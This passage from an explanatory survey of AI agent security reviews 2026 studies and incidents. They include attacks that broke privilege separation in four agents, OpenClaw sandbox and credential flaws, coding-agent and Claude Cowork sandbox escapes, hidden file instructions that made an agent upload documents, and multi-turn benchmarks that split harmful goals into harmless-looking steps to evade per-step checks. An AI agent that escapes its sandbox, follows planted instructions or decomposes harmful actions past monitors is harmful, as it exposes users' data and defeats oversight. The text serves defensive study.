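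Malicious skills are hard to detect partly because they need not contain malicious code. In VirusTotal's October data, 62% of the malicious skills had none, only harmful instructions in plain language. Many legitimate skills need access keys, for example, so a scanner has to judge whether an instruction to read one serves the skill's stated purpose.

A skill can also change after it passes a scan. The August case involved copies of existing skills to which attackers later added malicious code. Checks closer to the time of use could help. In June, VirusTotal (2026) described tools that check files while OpenClaw or another agent, Hermes, is working. By default, the agent carries on if it cannot reach VirusTotal, which keeps it usable during an outage but goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default.

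## Where do today's agent systems fail to separate privileges?

How much damage a planted instruction or a malicious skill can do depends on how well the software around the model keeps users, skills and the host's files apart. If it keeps them apart, an attacker who misleads the model gains little. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested this separation in four popular agents, and each failed to stop at least seven of 16 attacks.

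### The agent as an operating system

Their study compares agents with operating systems. Most parts of an agent have a counterpart that engineers have protected for decades.

| Part of the agent | Counterpart in an operating system |
| --- | --- |
| Language model | User, treated as untrusted |
| Runtime | Kernel |
| Tools | System calls |
| Skills | Programs |
| Context | Memory |
| Files | Disk storage |
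| Gateway, which handles messages | Network |
| Timers | Scheduler |

Pirch and colleagues class the model as a user because attackers can deceive it, although its role in deciding what happens next might suggest a comparison to the kernel. An operating system has to protect other users' files no matter what one user types. Similarly, a runtime should enforce its limits even when an attacker controls everything the model outputs.

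Many agents run their tools, memory, file access and the checks on all of these in one application, with the rights of one account. An agent that can edit the application's files may therefore be able to remove the checks. Most runtimes do not yet work like an operating-system kernel, whose checks ordinary programs cannot switch off.

Rules on tools are also easier to bypass than rules on system calls. Almost every program that reads a file has to use the same system call, but an agent can often reach the file through several tools, so a rule attached to one tool doesn't cover the others. A malicious skill may also replace a trusted tool with its own version.

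The context differs most from its operating-system counterpart, memory. Each process on a computer has its own memory, whereas all the tools in a task add their results to one shared context. None of the four agents deliberately separates these results. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs, but they do not build or test such a system.

### Four agents, 16 attacks

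The researchers chose the project with the most GitHub stars from each of four design approaches:

- **OpenClaw** aims for as many features as possible.
- **IronClaw** puts security first. It runs many of its tools in a sandbox and limits the web addresses they can contact.
- **Nanobot** keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it.
- **NemoClaw**, from Nvidia, runs an unmodified copy of OpenClaw inside a container with a filtered network connection.

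The 16 attacks fall into five groups. Two target the tool interface, for example by having a skill download and run new code. Five target the isolation between users, skills and memory. Five more try to get past the sandbox to change the agent's code or settings, or to read its system prompt (its standing instructions) and stored credentials. Two test whether the agent will message strangers or open arbitrary web addresses, and the last two tamper with its logs or evade its security audit.

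Eleven of the attacks are carried out by someone who can send the agent messages, and the other five by the developer of a malicious skill. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each agent. Some attacks did not apply to every agent, mainly because the agent lacked the feature they target.

| Group | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
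| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **Total** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

OpenClaw failed every test, although its developers had published a threat model and built in some policy checks. Pirch and colleagues blame its many features and immature code. OpenClaw's security audit, for instance, checks for a dangerous type of function call but detects only one way of writing it.

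Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's having only seven failures to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. But Nanobot also had seven failures, and it blocked eight attacks, while IronClaw blocked five. However, the researchers had turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, because the project's documentation recommends it.

Two attacks worked on all four agents, none of which had any protection against them. In one, a user could obtain another user's data. In the other, an attacker could make the agent message people who had not contacted it.

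### What partial protection leaves open

NemoClaw has the most complete sandbox of the four, yet 11 attacks succeeded against it. Its container protects the host from the agent, but the users' sessions, the memory and the logs are all inside the same container. All five isolation attacks worked because the container doesn't protect users from each other. NemoClaw's network filter stopped the agent from opening arbitrary web addresses, but the agent could still send unauthorized messages through the chat service it needs for work.

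A single sandbox failure can also be serious. IronClaw blocked four of the five sandbox attacks, but the fifth let a user change the agent's settings and so disable security measures. NemoClaw's one sandbox failure, which revealed its system prompt, was less serious.

Each agent has a different set of protections, so Pirch and colleagues conclude that developers could improve security by combining these protections, without new research. This would not stop the two attacks that worked on every agent, because no agent has a defense against them.

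### The model or the architecture?

The main tests used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. To see how much the choice of model affected the results, the researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models.

| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw | Successful attacks on IronClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
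| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

IronClaw's results barely changed with GPT-5.5, which is the main reason Pirch and colleagues attribute the failures to architecture. In the one attack where GPT-5.5 did better, it still retrieved another user's secret but redacted part of it in the reply. The software had let the agent read the secret, and only the model's redaction kept the attacker from seeing all of it.

OpenClaw's results support the argument less well, since GPT-5.5 cut the successful attacks from 16 to five. To save money, the researchers did not rewrite their prompts for OpenClaw, so a more persistent attacker might have done better, but the choice of model still clearly made a difference. A narrower version of the architectural claim holds. Refusing a request doesn't change the agent's rights, so the same attack can succeed once someone finds wording that the model accepts.

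The totals also depend on who is using the agent. OpenClaw's maintainers design it for one trusted owner, and it is normal for that owner to ask it to open a web page or change a setting. This study counts the same request from a colleague as an attack. The results apply directly to an assistant that several people share, but for a single owner they mostly show what a planted instruction could do if the model followed it.

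The study also covers only one agent of each design, mostly with the recommended default settings. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so the results show which attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Pirch and colleagues left out complex exploit chains, reasoning that agents should first withstand direct attacks, so an agent that passed every test could still be insecure. They tested OpenClaw version 2026.4.15 and reported their findings to all four development teams. A week later, OpenClaw's developers fixed several serious flaws in its sandbox and access checks.

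### Where OpenClaw's reported flaws occur

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 190 OpenClaw security advisories (public notices of flaws in a product) by the layer of the system in which each flaw occurred. These advisories came from an audit in February 2026. They later extended the count to 470 advisories, up to April 15.

| Layer | What it does | February | April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 46 (24%) | 77 (16%) |
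| Gateway | Connects the system's parts and checks their credentials | 40 (21%) | 121 (26%) |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 40 (21%) | 69 (15%) |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages from chat services | 35 (18%) | 119 (25%) |
| Container boundary | Separates tools from the host | 17 (9%) | 39 (8%) |
| Plugins and skills | Add new abilities | 7 (4%) | 28 (6%) |
| Context window | Holds what the model reads | 5 (3%) | 11 (2%) |
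| Other layers | Host system, model provider, links between agents | 0 | 6 (1%) |

These figures partly reflect where researchers looked. The first batch of advisories came from a coordinated audit, and many more people joined the search afterward, so the growth in reported gateway flaws doesn't mean the gateway became less secure. The flaws' causes are more informative than their number.

The command policy evaluated a command by its text, on the assumption that the shell would interpret the text the same way, but the shell could interpret it differently. In February, the developers fixed three ways around the policy as separate bugs, although all three came from this assumption. In the messaging layer, developers had written the 15 integrations independently, and many repeated the mistake of trusting names that users can change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity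 check would have prevented all 13 advisories of this type.

OpenClaw passed its container settings to Docker, the program that runs the containers, without checking them, so anyone who could influence those settings could remove the container's isolation. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests that the isolation had depended almost entirely on Docker's defaults.

OpenClaw also stored messages sent from one agent session to another as if the user had typed them. An attacker who influenced one session could give orders in another. The software now records where such messages come from and labels them for the model. This is a simple form of the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues recommend for preventing confused-deputy attacks.

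Suwansathit and colleagues see a common pattern in these cases, in which each layer applies its own trust rules and no single policy covers the whole system. Their main example combines flaws that advisories rated moderate or high. Two parts of OpenClaw accepted a connection address from the agent without checking it, which could expose a gateway credential. Another part let anyone with that credential change the rules about which commands may run. Together, these flaws let an attacker get from a model's tool call to running commands on the host. The developers have fixed them all, but fixing one layer does not uncover wrong assumptions about it built into the next layer.

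### Claw Chain

On May 15, 2026, the security company Cyera published four more OpenClaw flaws that an attacker could combine. Its report, *Claw Chain* (2026), scores each out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

| Flaw | Boundary that failed | Effect | Cyera's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-44112 | Sandbox, when writing files | An attacker can change files outside the sandbox | 9.6 (critical) |
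| CVE-2026-44115 | Check on commands | A command that passes the check can reveal stored keys | 8.8 (high) |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Line between the owner and other local programs | A local program can gain the owner's control over OpenClaw | 7.8 (high) |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Sandbox, when reading files | An attacker can read files outside the sandbox | 7.7 (high) |

An attacker would first need to run code inside the sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection. The flaws would then let the attacker steal credentials, take over the owner's controls and make lasting changes to the host. Cyera notes that each stage could look like normal agent activity to conventional security tools.

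Both sandbox flaws arose because OpenClaw checked a file's location before using the file, and the file's name could come to point somewhere else in between. The new version checks the real destination before writing and the opened file before returning its contents. In the owner flaw, OpenClaw trusted a label that the requesting program supplied about itself. Owners and other clients now get separate access tokens, according to the project's advisory, which is reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*. Cyera dates the fixes for all four flaws to April 23, and the advisories for the sandbox and owner flaws list 2026.4.22 as the patched version.

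Severity ratings for the sandbox flaws differ. The project's advisory for the writing flaw, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), rates it 5.3, or moderate. *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the same 9.6 as Cyera, and 8.4 on a newer version of the scale. GitHub's advisory database rates the reading flaw 5.3, according to Kodem Security's *CVE-2026-44113*.

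The project gave the writing flaw a lower score by assuming that an attack is difficult and that its effects stay within one security domain. An attack is difficult, because the attacker has to switch the file's destination at exactly the right moment. But a sandbox is meant to separate the agent from the host, so a file written outside it crosses from one domain into the other.

Cyera cites two internet scans, which found about 65,000 and 180,000 publicly reachable OpenClaw servers. These figures include servers that already had the patch. They are also a poor measure of how many people the sandbox flaws affected, because those flaws affected people who had turned on a sandbox called OpenShell. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without a sandbox, so an attacker who can run code already has the account's rights and doesn't need a sandbox escape.

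### Coding agents and the files they leave behind

Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of their study. Two months later, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven ways to bypass the protections of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

In most cases, the agent wrote a file that it had permission to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran or trusted that file, without the agent ever breaking its sandbox. Code editors constantly handle files this way, since they automatically scan projects, load settings and start helper programs. These helpers have the user's full rights and use them to run the file the agent supplied, which makes them confused deputies like Hardy's compiler.

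| Product | Boundary that failed | Maker's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach a privileged Docker service outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran a program that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | The sandbox's rules missed some settings for Git, the version-control system | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Settings in the project folder could start commands outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
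| Codex | A list of safe commands checked a command's name but not its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for the researchers |
| Antigravity | The sandbox blocked listed dangers and allowed everything else | Google accepted the finding but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had written | Google accepted the finding but lowered its severity |

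Google considered the two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit because the user would have to trust a malicious project or be tricked. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* in July. Cohen and colleagues reply that developers open other people's projects every day. Their point is strong for agents, which people often use to examine unfamiliar code.

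A trust prompt can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, opening a project was enough to run an attacker's code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading those settings.

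Similar problems affect many more products. A presentation at the security conference Black Hat (2026) listed 26 reports of command injection across 16 coding agents. In command injection, an attacker gets a program to run unintended commands. Only seven of the reports had an official flaw number, and five of those numbers were not yet public, so a search of the official records at the time would have missed most of them.

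### Claude Cowork on the Mac

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a stronger barrier than most coding agents. When it works locally, it runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Anthropic chose this design because it could not expect office workers to judge whether a shell command is safe. In the original version, according to Anthropic, the virtual machine could access only a settings folder and the folder the user selected on the computer.

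On July 23, 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that an agent in Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its virtual machine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only the virtual machine's root account was supposed to use. A flaw in the Linux kernel let the agent's ordinary account become root, a standard case of vertical escalation. The agent could then read and change any file that the Mac's user could, including login keys and cloud credentials. The researchers estimated that the problem had exposed about 500,000 people.

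The kernel flaw did so much damage because the Mac shared more than the selected folder with the virtual machine. Root access inside the virtual machine therefore exposed the rest of the user's files.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not directly fix the flaw. The next version of Cowork avoids the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default, but in late July people who chose to run it locally were still exposed unless they tightened their settings. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, describes the issue as only partially mitigated.

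In an earlier Cowork flaw that required no escape, instructions hidden in a file led Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic concludes that the parts a company builds itself tend to fail before well-tested ones such as the virtual machine software. The July escape only partly fits this conclusion, since it also depended on a flaw in Linux, one of the most heavily tested programs in use.

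Anthropic has also rejected a report from the security company Armadin, which found a way to run commands as root inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and remove the sandbox's network restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that the attack did not qualify because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. In a separate flaw on the Mac, Cowork did not check whether someone had altered its virtual machine's files. Exploiting that flaw also requires the ability to run code on the computer, and Rapid7 advises users to upgrade to a version later than 1.2278.0.

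Anthropic's argument is reasonable for attacks of this kind, because someone who can already run code under the user's account can read the user's files without Cowork. It does not apply to the July escape, which began inside the virtual machine with one short message to the agent.

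## Why does checking one step at a time miss harmful sequences?

In most of the sandbox escapes that Cohen and colleagues reported, the coding agent wrote a file it had permission to write, and the harm came later, when a program outside the sandbox ran or trusted that file. Someone checking only the write would have had little reason to refuse it. Flaws in the products made those escapes possible, but a sequence of permitted actions can also cause harm when all the software works as designed.

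### Three permitted actions

Suppose a company's agent is handling a customer's complaint about a delayed project. It makes three tool calls:

1. It reads the customer's private record.
2. It writes a summary of the record to a folder that the project team shares.
3. It syncs the folder to an outside partner that works on the project.

The company's rules permit each of the three calls. The agent needs customer records to answer complaints, the team keeps its notes in the shared folder, and the partner needs current project files. But together, the calls send the partner a summary of a private record. No attacker is involved, and the agent uses only rights it already has.

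The order of the calls matters. If the agent syncs the folder first and writes the summary afterward, the partner receives only the older files, at least until the next sync. An unordered list of the actions is therefore not enough to tell whether a disclosure took place. Many shared folders also sync automatically, in which case the record of the agent's steps ends with an ordinary note to colleagues and doesn't include the sync.

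### What a check on one step can decide

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, give definitions that help make the problem exact. They describe an agent's problem as a tuple *M* = (*X*, *O*, *A*, *T*), where *X* is the set of possible task instructions, *O* the observations that the environment can return, *A* the possible actions and *T* the maximum number of steps. The context starts with the instruction, so *c_0* = (*x*). At each step *t*, three things happen:

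- The model chooses an action *a_t* on the basis of the context so far, *c_{t−1}*.
- The environment returns an observation *o_t*, such as the contents of a file.
- Both join the context, so that *c_t* = (*c_{t−1}*, *a_t*, *o_t*).

An agent's whole run is the trajectory *τ* = (*x*, *a_1*, *o_1*, …, *a_T*, *o_T*), and the output of one step is a small part of it. A model that answers a single question produces only one output, so checking that output covers everything the model did.

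A step check can be written as a function *g*(*s*, *a*) that takes the current state *s* and a proposed action *a* and returns "allow" or "refuse". It permits a trajectory if it allows every step. A rule such as "private data never leaves the company" instead classifies whole trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable.

Suppose every pair of state and action in a harmful trajectory also occurs in some acceptable trajectory. A step-by-step check that allows all acceptable trajectories must allow each of those pairs, so it also allows the harmful trajectory. Blocking the harmful trajectory requires refusing at least one of the pairs, which also blocks some legitimate work.

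The shared-folder example fits this description. The agent reads the same record whenever it answers the customer directly. It also writes summaries to the folder on days when nobody syncs it, and syncs the folder when its files are harmless. If the check receives only the names of the folder and the partner, it cannot distinguish the harmful sync from a harmless one.

This argument depends on what the state *s* includes. If each file carried a label recording its private origin, the check could refuse the sync and still allow others. Tracking where data came from is one way to supply that information. At the extreme, *s* could include the entire context. Luo and colleagues' detector does something similar. It gives a verdict at every step based on the model's internal state after processing the whole history. The failure comes from deciding without a memory of earlier steps, rather than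 from deciding at each step.

Even the full context can omit an important step. The agent may have written the summary in yesterday's session and synced the folder in today's, or a colleague may have moved the file in between.

Researchers often call these agents "multi-turn", but they use the term in different ways. Luo and colleagues use it for a single instruction that leads to many commands, which amounts to one turn with many steps. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages, and reports that checks on single actions failed in that setting. The difference affects which defenses make sense. A filter on user messages has several chances to catch a request spread over a conversation, but when one harmless message leads to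 fifty commands, any harm is in the commands, which the filter doesn't check.

### Can anyone predict where permitted commands will lead?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a closely related problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They asked whether a series of permitted commands could ever give someone a right that they should not have. They represented a computer system as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or process) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object.

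Commands change the table. Each one tests whether certain rights are present and, if so, carries out a fixed list of operations, which can add or remove a right or create or destroy a subject or object. For instance, one command lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it.

A command leaks a right if it puts that right into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak of that right. Because owners often share files on purpose, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before running the test, so that the test shows only what the remaining subjects could do.

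They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system. Their proof constructs a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and ownership rights link the subjects in order.
2. Other rights record the symbol in each cell, the machine's position on the tape and its current state.
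3. Each command performs one move of the machine, and creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape.
4. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system. Each command in the construction examines one or two subjects and makes a few changes, so it is easy to check on its own, but a sequence of such commands can carry out any computation.

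Harrison and colleagues also showed that an algorithm can decide the problem when each command performs only one operation. The problem is still NP-complete for this class as a whole, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The restriction also excludes most practical systems. Even creating a file on Unix takes two operations in their model, one to create it and another to record its owner.

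In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the proof for the restricted case. The proof wrongly assumed that commands that remove rights or destroy objects don't affect safety. They corrected the proof, and the main undecidability result still holds.

### What the theorem means for a real system

A real computer can hold only a limited number of users and files, so the undecidability result doesn't strictly apply to it. In principle, someone could list every state the system can reach and look for a leak, but the list may be far too long. Ten users, ten files and three possible rights give 300 entries that can each be present or absent, so there are about 10^90 possible tables. Harrison and colleagues proved that when commands cannot create anything new, the problem is complete for polynomial space, which means that solving it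 probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the system in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and many real systems have more structure. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, because they can still prove that a particular system is safe. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) criticize the common belief that safety is undecidable wherever owners control access to their own files. They give an algorithm for deciding safety in Graham and Denning's scheme, an early and influential one of this type, and its running time grows only with the cube of the input size.

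Li and Tripunitara also object to removing trusted subjects from the table, since someone else might use one as an intermediary. Their method keeps these subjects but assumes they never start a change. An AI agent doesn't fit that assumption either, because even though its owner may trust it, a planted instruction can lead it to start a change on an outsider's behalf. It is safer to analyze the agent as an untrusted subject with all its current rights, which matches Pirch and colleagues' advice to treat the model as an untrusted user.

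The theorem also concerns whether a harmful sequence exists, not how likely an agent is to produce it. And it is about rights, so it doesn't cover every disclosure. In the shared-folder example, the partner never gains the right to open the customer's record, so an access matrix could pass the safety test even though the partner reads the summary.

### A model with an efficient test

Other researchers looked for models simple enough to analyze. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that protection mechanisms that look simple can interact in extremely complex ways. Their work led to the take-grant model, which represents a system as a graph. Its points are subjects and objects, and each arrow between them carries a list of rights. A subject with the "take" right over another point can acquire the rights that point holds, and a subject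 with the "grant" right can pass its own rights to that point.

The rules are the same for every system, which makes the analysis much easier. Some sequence of moves can give someone a right if and only if certain paths exist in the starting graph. Checking for these paths takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if subjects can create any number of new objects.

Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, covers the movement of information as well as rights. Two of the rules he uses are enough to find the disclosure in the shared-folder example, if the sync counts as permission for the partner to read the folder:

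- **Post:** The agent can write to the folder and the partner can read it, so information can pass from the agent to the partner.
- **Spy:** The partner can learn what the agent passes on, and the agent can read the customer's record, so the partner can learn what the record contains.

The graph therefore shows that information in the record can reach the partner, even if no sequence of moves gives the partner the right to open the record. Bishop presents a graph where this happens and shows that testing whether information can reach someone also takes time proportional to the graph's size.

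This test has limits for an agent with broad access because it assumes that all subjects cooperate and that information moves wherever it can. If an agent can read every record and write to every folder, the test will show that almost anyone who can open a folder can learn almost anything. That accurately describes what the agent's rights make possible, but it doesn't help anyone tell a summary of a private record from a meeting agenda. The model also needs additions before it can represent real software, though Bishop concluded in his thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems* (1984), that with suitable extensions it can find security flaws in existing systems.

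A similar problem arises when organizations connect computers that each have their own security approval. An opponent may be able to pass data improperly from one machine to the next without defeating any single system rated high enough for that flow of data. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm that finds such paths, with a running time that grows moderately with the number of computers, connections and classes of data and users. Engineers can therefore analyze combinations efficiently when they can describe the parts and their connections precisely. An agent's tools and accounts are easier to describe this way than the text that influences the model.

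### Counting sequences

Testing every sequence directly is rarely possible. Testing ten possible actions individually would take ten tests, but an agent with those actions has 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten steps. Ten is also a low estimate of the number of actions, because the same tool call with a different file or recipient may need a separate test.

Most of the 100,000 sequences come from reordering the same actions. If order didn't matter, there would be only 2,002 combinations to test. But the shared-folder example is harmful in one order and harmless in another, so a tester cannot safely ignore order.

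The total still exaggerates the difficulty, because a tester doesn't need to try every sequence to find a problem. If reading the record, writing the summary and syncing the folder are three of the ten actions, 856 of the 100,000 sequences contain them in the harmful order, whether or not other actions come before, between or after them. Random testing would therefore find one about every 117 attempts. With a hundred possible actions, the share falls to about one in 100,000, which makes random testing much less useful. A tester can do better by starting with the harm, such as the partner receiving private data, and working backward through the few actions that could cause it.

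### Adding up the chance of failure

Separately, a low failure rate per step can still make failure likely over a long run. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of failing at least once in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The failure rate per step would have to fall to about one in 20,000 to bring that chance down to 1%.

Each of an agent's steps depends on earlier ones, because each action and its result become part of the context for the next decision. A planted instruction may influence every step after the agent reads it. An early mistake about which folder is private can lead to several more, though the agent may notice and correct it. Some tasks are also riskier than others, so failures tend to occur in the same runs.

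The same failure rate per step can produce very different numbers of failed runs, depending on how the failures are distributed. If 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 1% per step, but only 1% of runs contain a failure. The rate is also 1% per step if every 200-step run contains exactly two failures, but then all the runs are affected. Developers therefore have to measure whole runs. A small group of bad runs pulled up Lim and Neo's overreach scores, which suggests some clustering of failures.

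The calculation also doesn't account for the shared-folder example, where no individual step counts as a failure. An agent could have a per-step failure rate of zero and still disclose the record.

### Severity scores and AutoJack

Security teams usually rate software flaws one at a time too. The standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the base score measures a flaw's severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The base score doesn't account for the environment in which the software runs. Software makers and public databases typically provide only the base score, so users are supposed to adjust it for their own systems.

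Adding the scores of several flaws doesn't solve the problem, because a score shows roughly where one flaw ranks among others, and the sum of such scores has no clear meaning. To create the scale, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of characteristics into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups' severity. It then ranked the groups with a method that chess organizations use to rank players, and converted the ranking into scores. The guide has a section on chained vulnerabilities, but an analyst can rate a chain only after someone has discovered that the flaws work together.

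In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an example it calls AutoJack, which affected a development version of AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft Research tool for prototyping agent systems. The software had a local control channel that could start other programs on the computer, and three of the channel's safeguards were missing or inadequate.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
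| Accept connections only from the same computer | A web page from outside cannot connect | The agent's browser runs on that computer, so a page it opens can connect |
| Require a login | The channel would check logins itself, so the general login check could skip it | The channel had no such check |
| Limit which programs the channel starts | Requests would name only suitable helper programs | The channel started whatever program a request named |

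Together, these flaws let a web page run programs with the rights of the account running AutoGen Studio. The attacker only had to get the agent to open the page, and the developer did not have to approve anything. Turning on a login for the rest of the application did not prevent the attack. The affected channel was never in the package that most people install, so the flaws exposed only developers who had built the software from its unfinished code.

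Someone who rates each flaw separately has to assume something about the other safeguards. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed to deliver RCE payloads* describes the three vulnerabilities as minor, which is questionable for a channel that starts any program named in a request. That channel would be very dangerous if outsiders could reach it, so it seems minor only if one assumes that the location and login checks keep them out. Likewise, the missing login seems less important if only the developer can connect. In this case, those assumptions were wrong.

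AutoJack also shows that a complete list of an agent's tool calls may not be enough to detect an attack. In Microsoft's demonstration, the user asked an agent to summarize a web page. When the agent opened the page, code on it contacted the control channel without any further decision by the model. A log of tool calls would show an agent reading a page as instructed. An investigator would also need a record of changes to the computer, such as the new program that AutoGen Studio had started.

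### Breaking one link

Single-step checks are still useful because an attack that needs several steps fails if any one of them is blocked. Microsoft lists two fixes for AutoJack. The channel now goes through the normal login check, and a connection request can no longer specify the program to start. The attack no longer works, even though Microsoft lists no change to the rule that accepts connections from the same computer.

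One repair can stop many attacks. Suppose the company's agent can read ten private sources and has ten ways to write what it finds to the shared folder. That makes a hundred routes to the partner, and all of them end with the sync. If a person has to approve the files before each sync, that one check covers all hundred routes, including those nobody has considered.

A long sequence can also give defenders several chances to stop an attack. If an attack needs three steps and each has an independent 50% chance of being refused, it succeeds in only 12.5% of attempts. But an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 74% chance of succeeding at least once. The checks may also share a weakness, so a disguise that works against one works against the others. And if the rules permit every step, as in the shared-folder example, checking each step won't stop the attack.

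Restricting a step that legitimate tasks also need hinders those tasks. For example, requiring approval for every file would slow the project. Strict checks therefore work best on steps that many harmful sequences need but few ordinary tasks use, such as sending files outside the company for the first time.

Removing a link also fails if the agent can replace it. An agent that cannot sync the folder may still be able to email the summary to the partner. An analyst can use the take-grant model to look for such substitutes by deleting a connection from the graph and running the test again. If the partner can still learn what is in the record, another route remains open.

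## What have multi-turn tests of agents found?

Rules that permit each step can let a harmful sequence through. To measure how often agents carry out such sequences, researchers give them the same harmful goal either in a single message or spread over several. Agents usually complete the goal more often when it is spread out. The measured gap ranges from a third of a percentage point to more than 60 points, partly because many comparisons also change something other than the number of messages.

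In most of these tests, the attacker is the user or someone who has taken over the user's account. The results therefore apply most directly to agents that serve many people, such as Goel's company assistant. They are weaker evidence about a private assistant with a well-meaning owner, because an attacker would have to plant text for the assistant to read.

### STAC: harmless steps, harmful result

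*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces 483 test cases in which every tool call except the last looks harmless. In the main example, an agent compresses an important document to save space, deletes the original because a compressed copy exists, and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only remaining copy.

Each case has four parts:

- a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office workspace, with its own tools
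- a harmful result that the attacker wants
- a chain of two to six tool calls that produces this result, which the researchers ran in advance to confirm that it works
- a conversation history in which the agent has already made every call but the last

An attacking model then has up to three messages in which to get the agent to make the final call. Across eight agent models, it succeeded in 80.0% of cases with the first message and in 91.2% by the third. By then, its success rate was above 90% against seven of the models and 77.8% against Magistral-Small. No model refused in more than 4% of cases, so Magistral-Small's failures to make the call came partly from lack of skill. All eight models, including GPT-4.1, are now old.

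The history is the weakest part of the design. The researchers wrote it in advance, so the agent under test never decided whether to take the early steps, and it might have refused one. Li, He and colleagues reply that a real attacker could also fabricate a history, for instance by taking over an account or using a system that accepts old message logs. That risk is real for some systems, but narrower than one would infer from the headline figure.

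The attacker in the main test also knew every tool and all the data in the environment. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 worked with a real file system and a real browser, and the attacker had to discover what was there. On 32 matched tasks, attacks with a prepared chain still succeeded more often than attacks that the model improvised (35.5% versus 12.5%). But these lower rates make the 91% figure look more like an upper limit than a typical result.

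### The same goal in one message and in several

Other researchers have run both versions of the same goals on different tools and newer models.

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of 365 harmful tasks for agents that use a terminal, files, a database, a browser or the note-taking service Notion. Each task has two versions, a single message and a sequence of about three messages.

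In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote DecompBench, a set of 253 tasks for real services such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. A language model split each task into about six requests. The researchers erased the agent's memory between requests to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to trick a payment agent. Each of 14 models received either the attacker's whole series of messages or only the last one.

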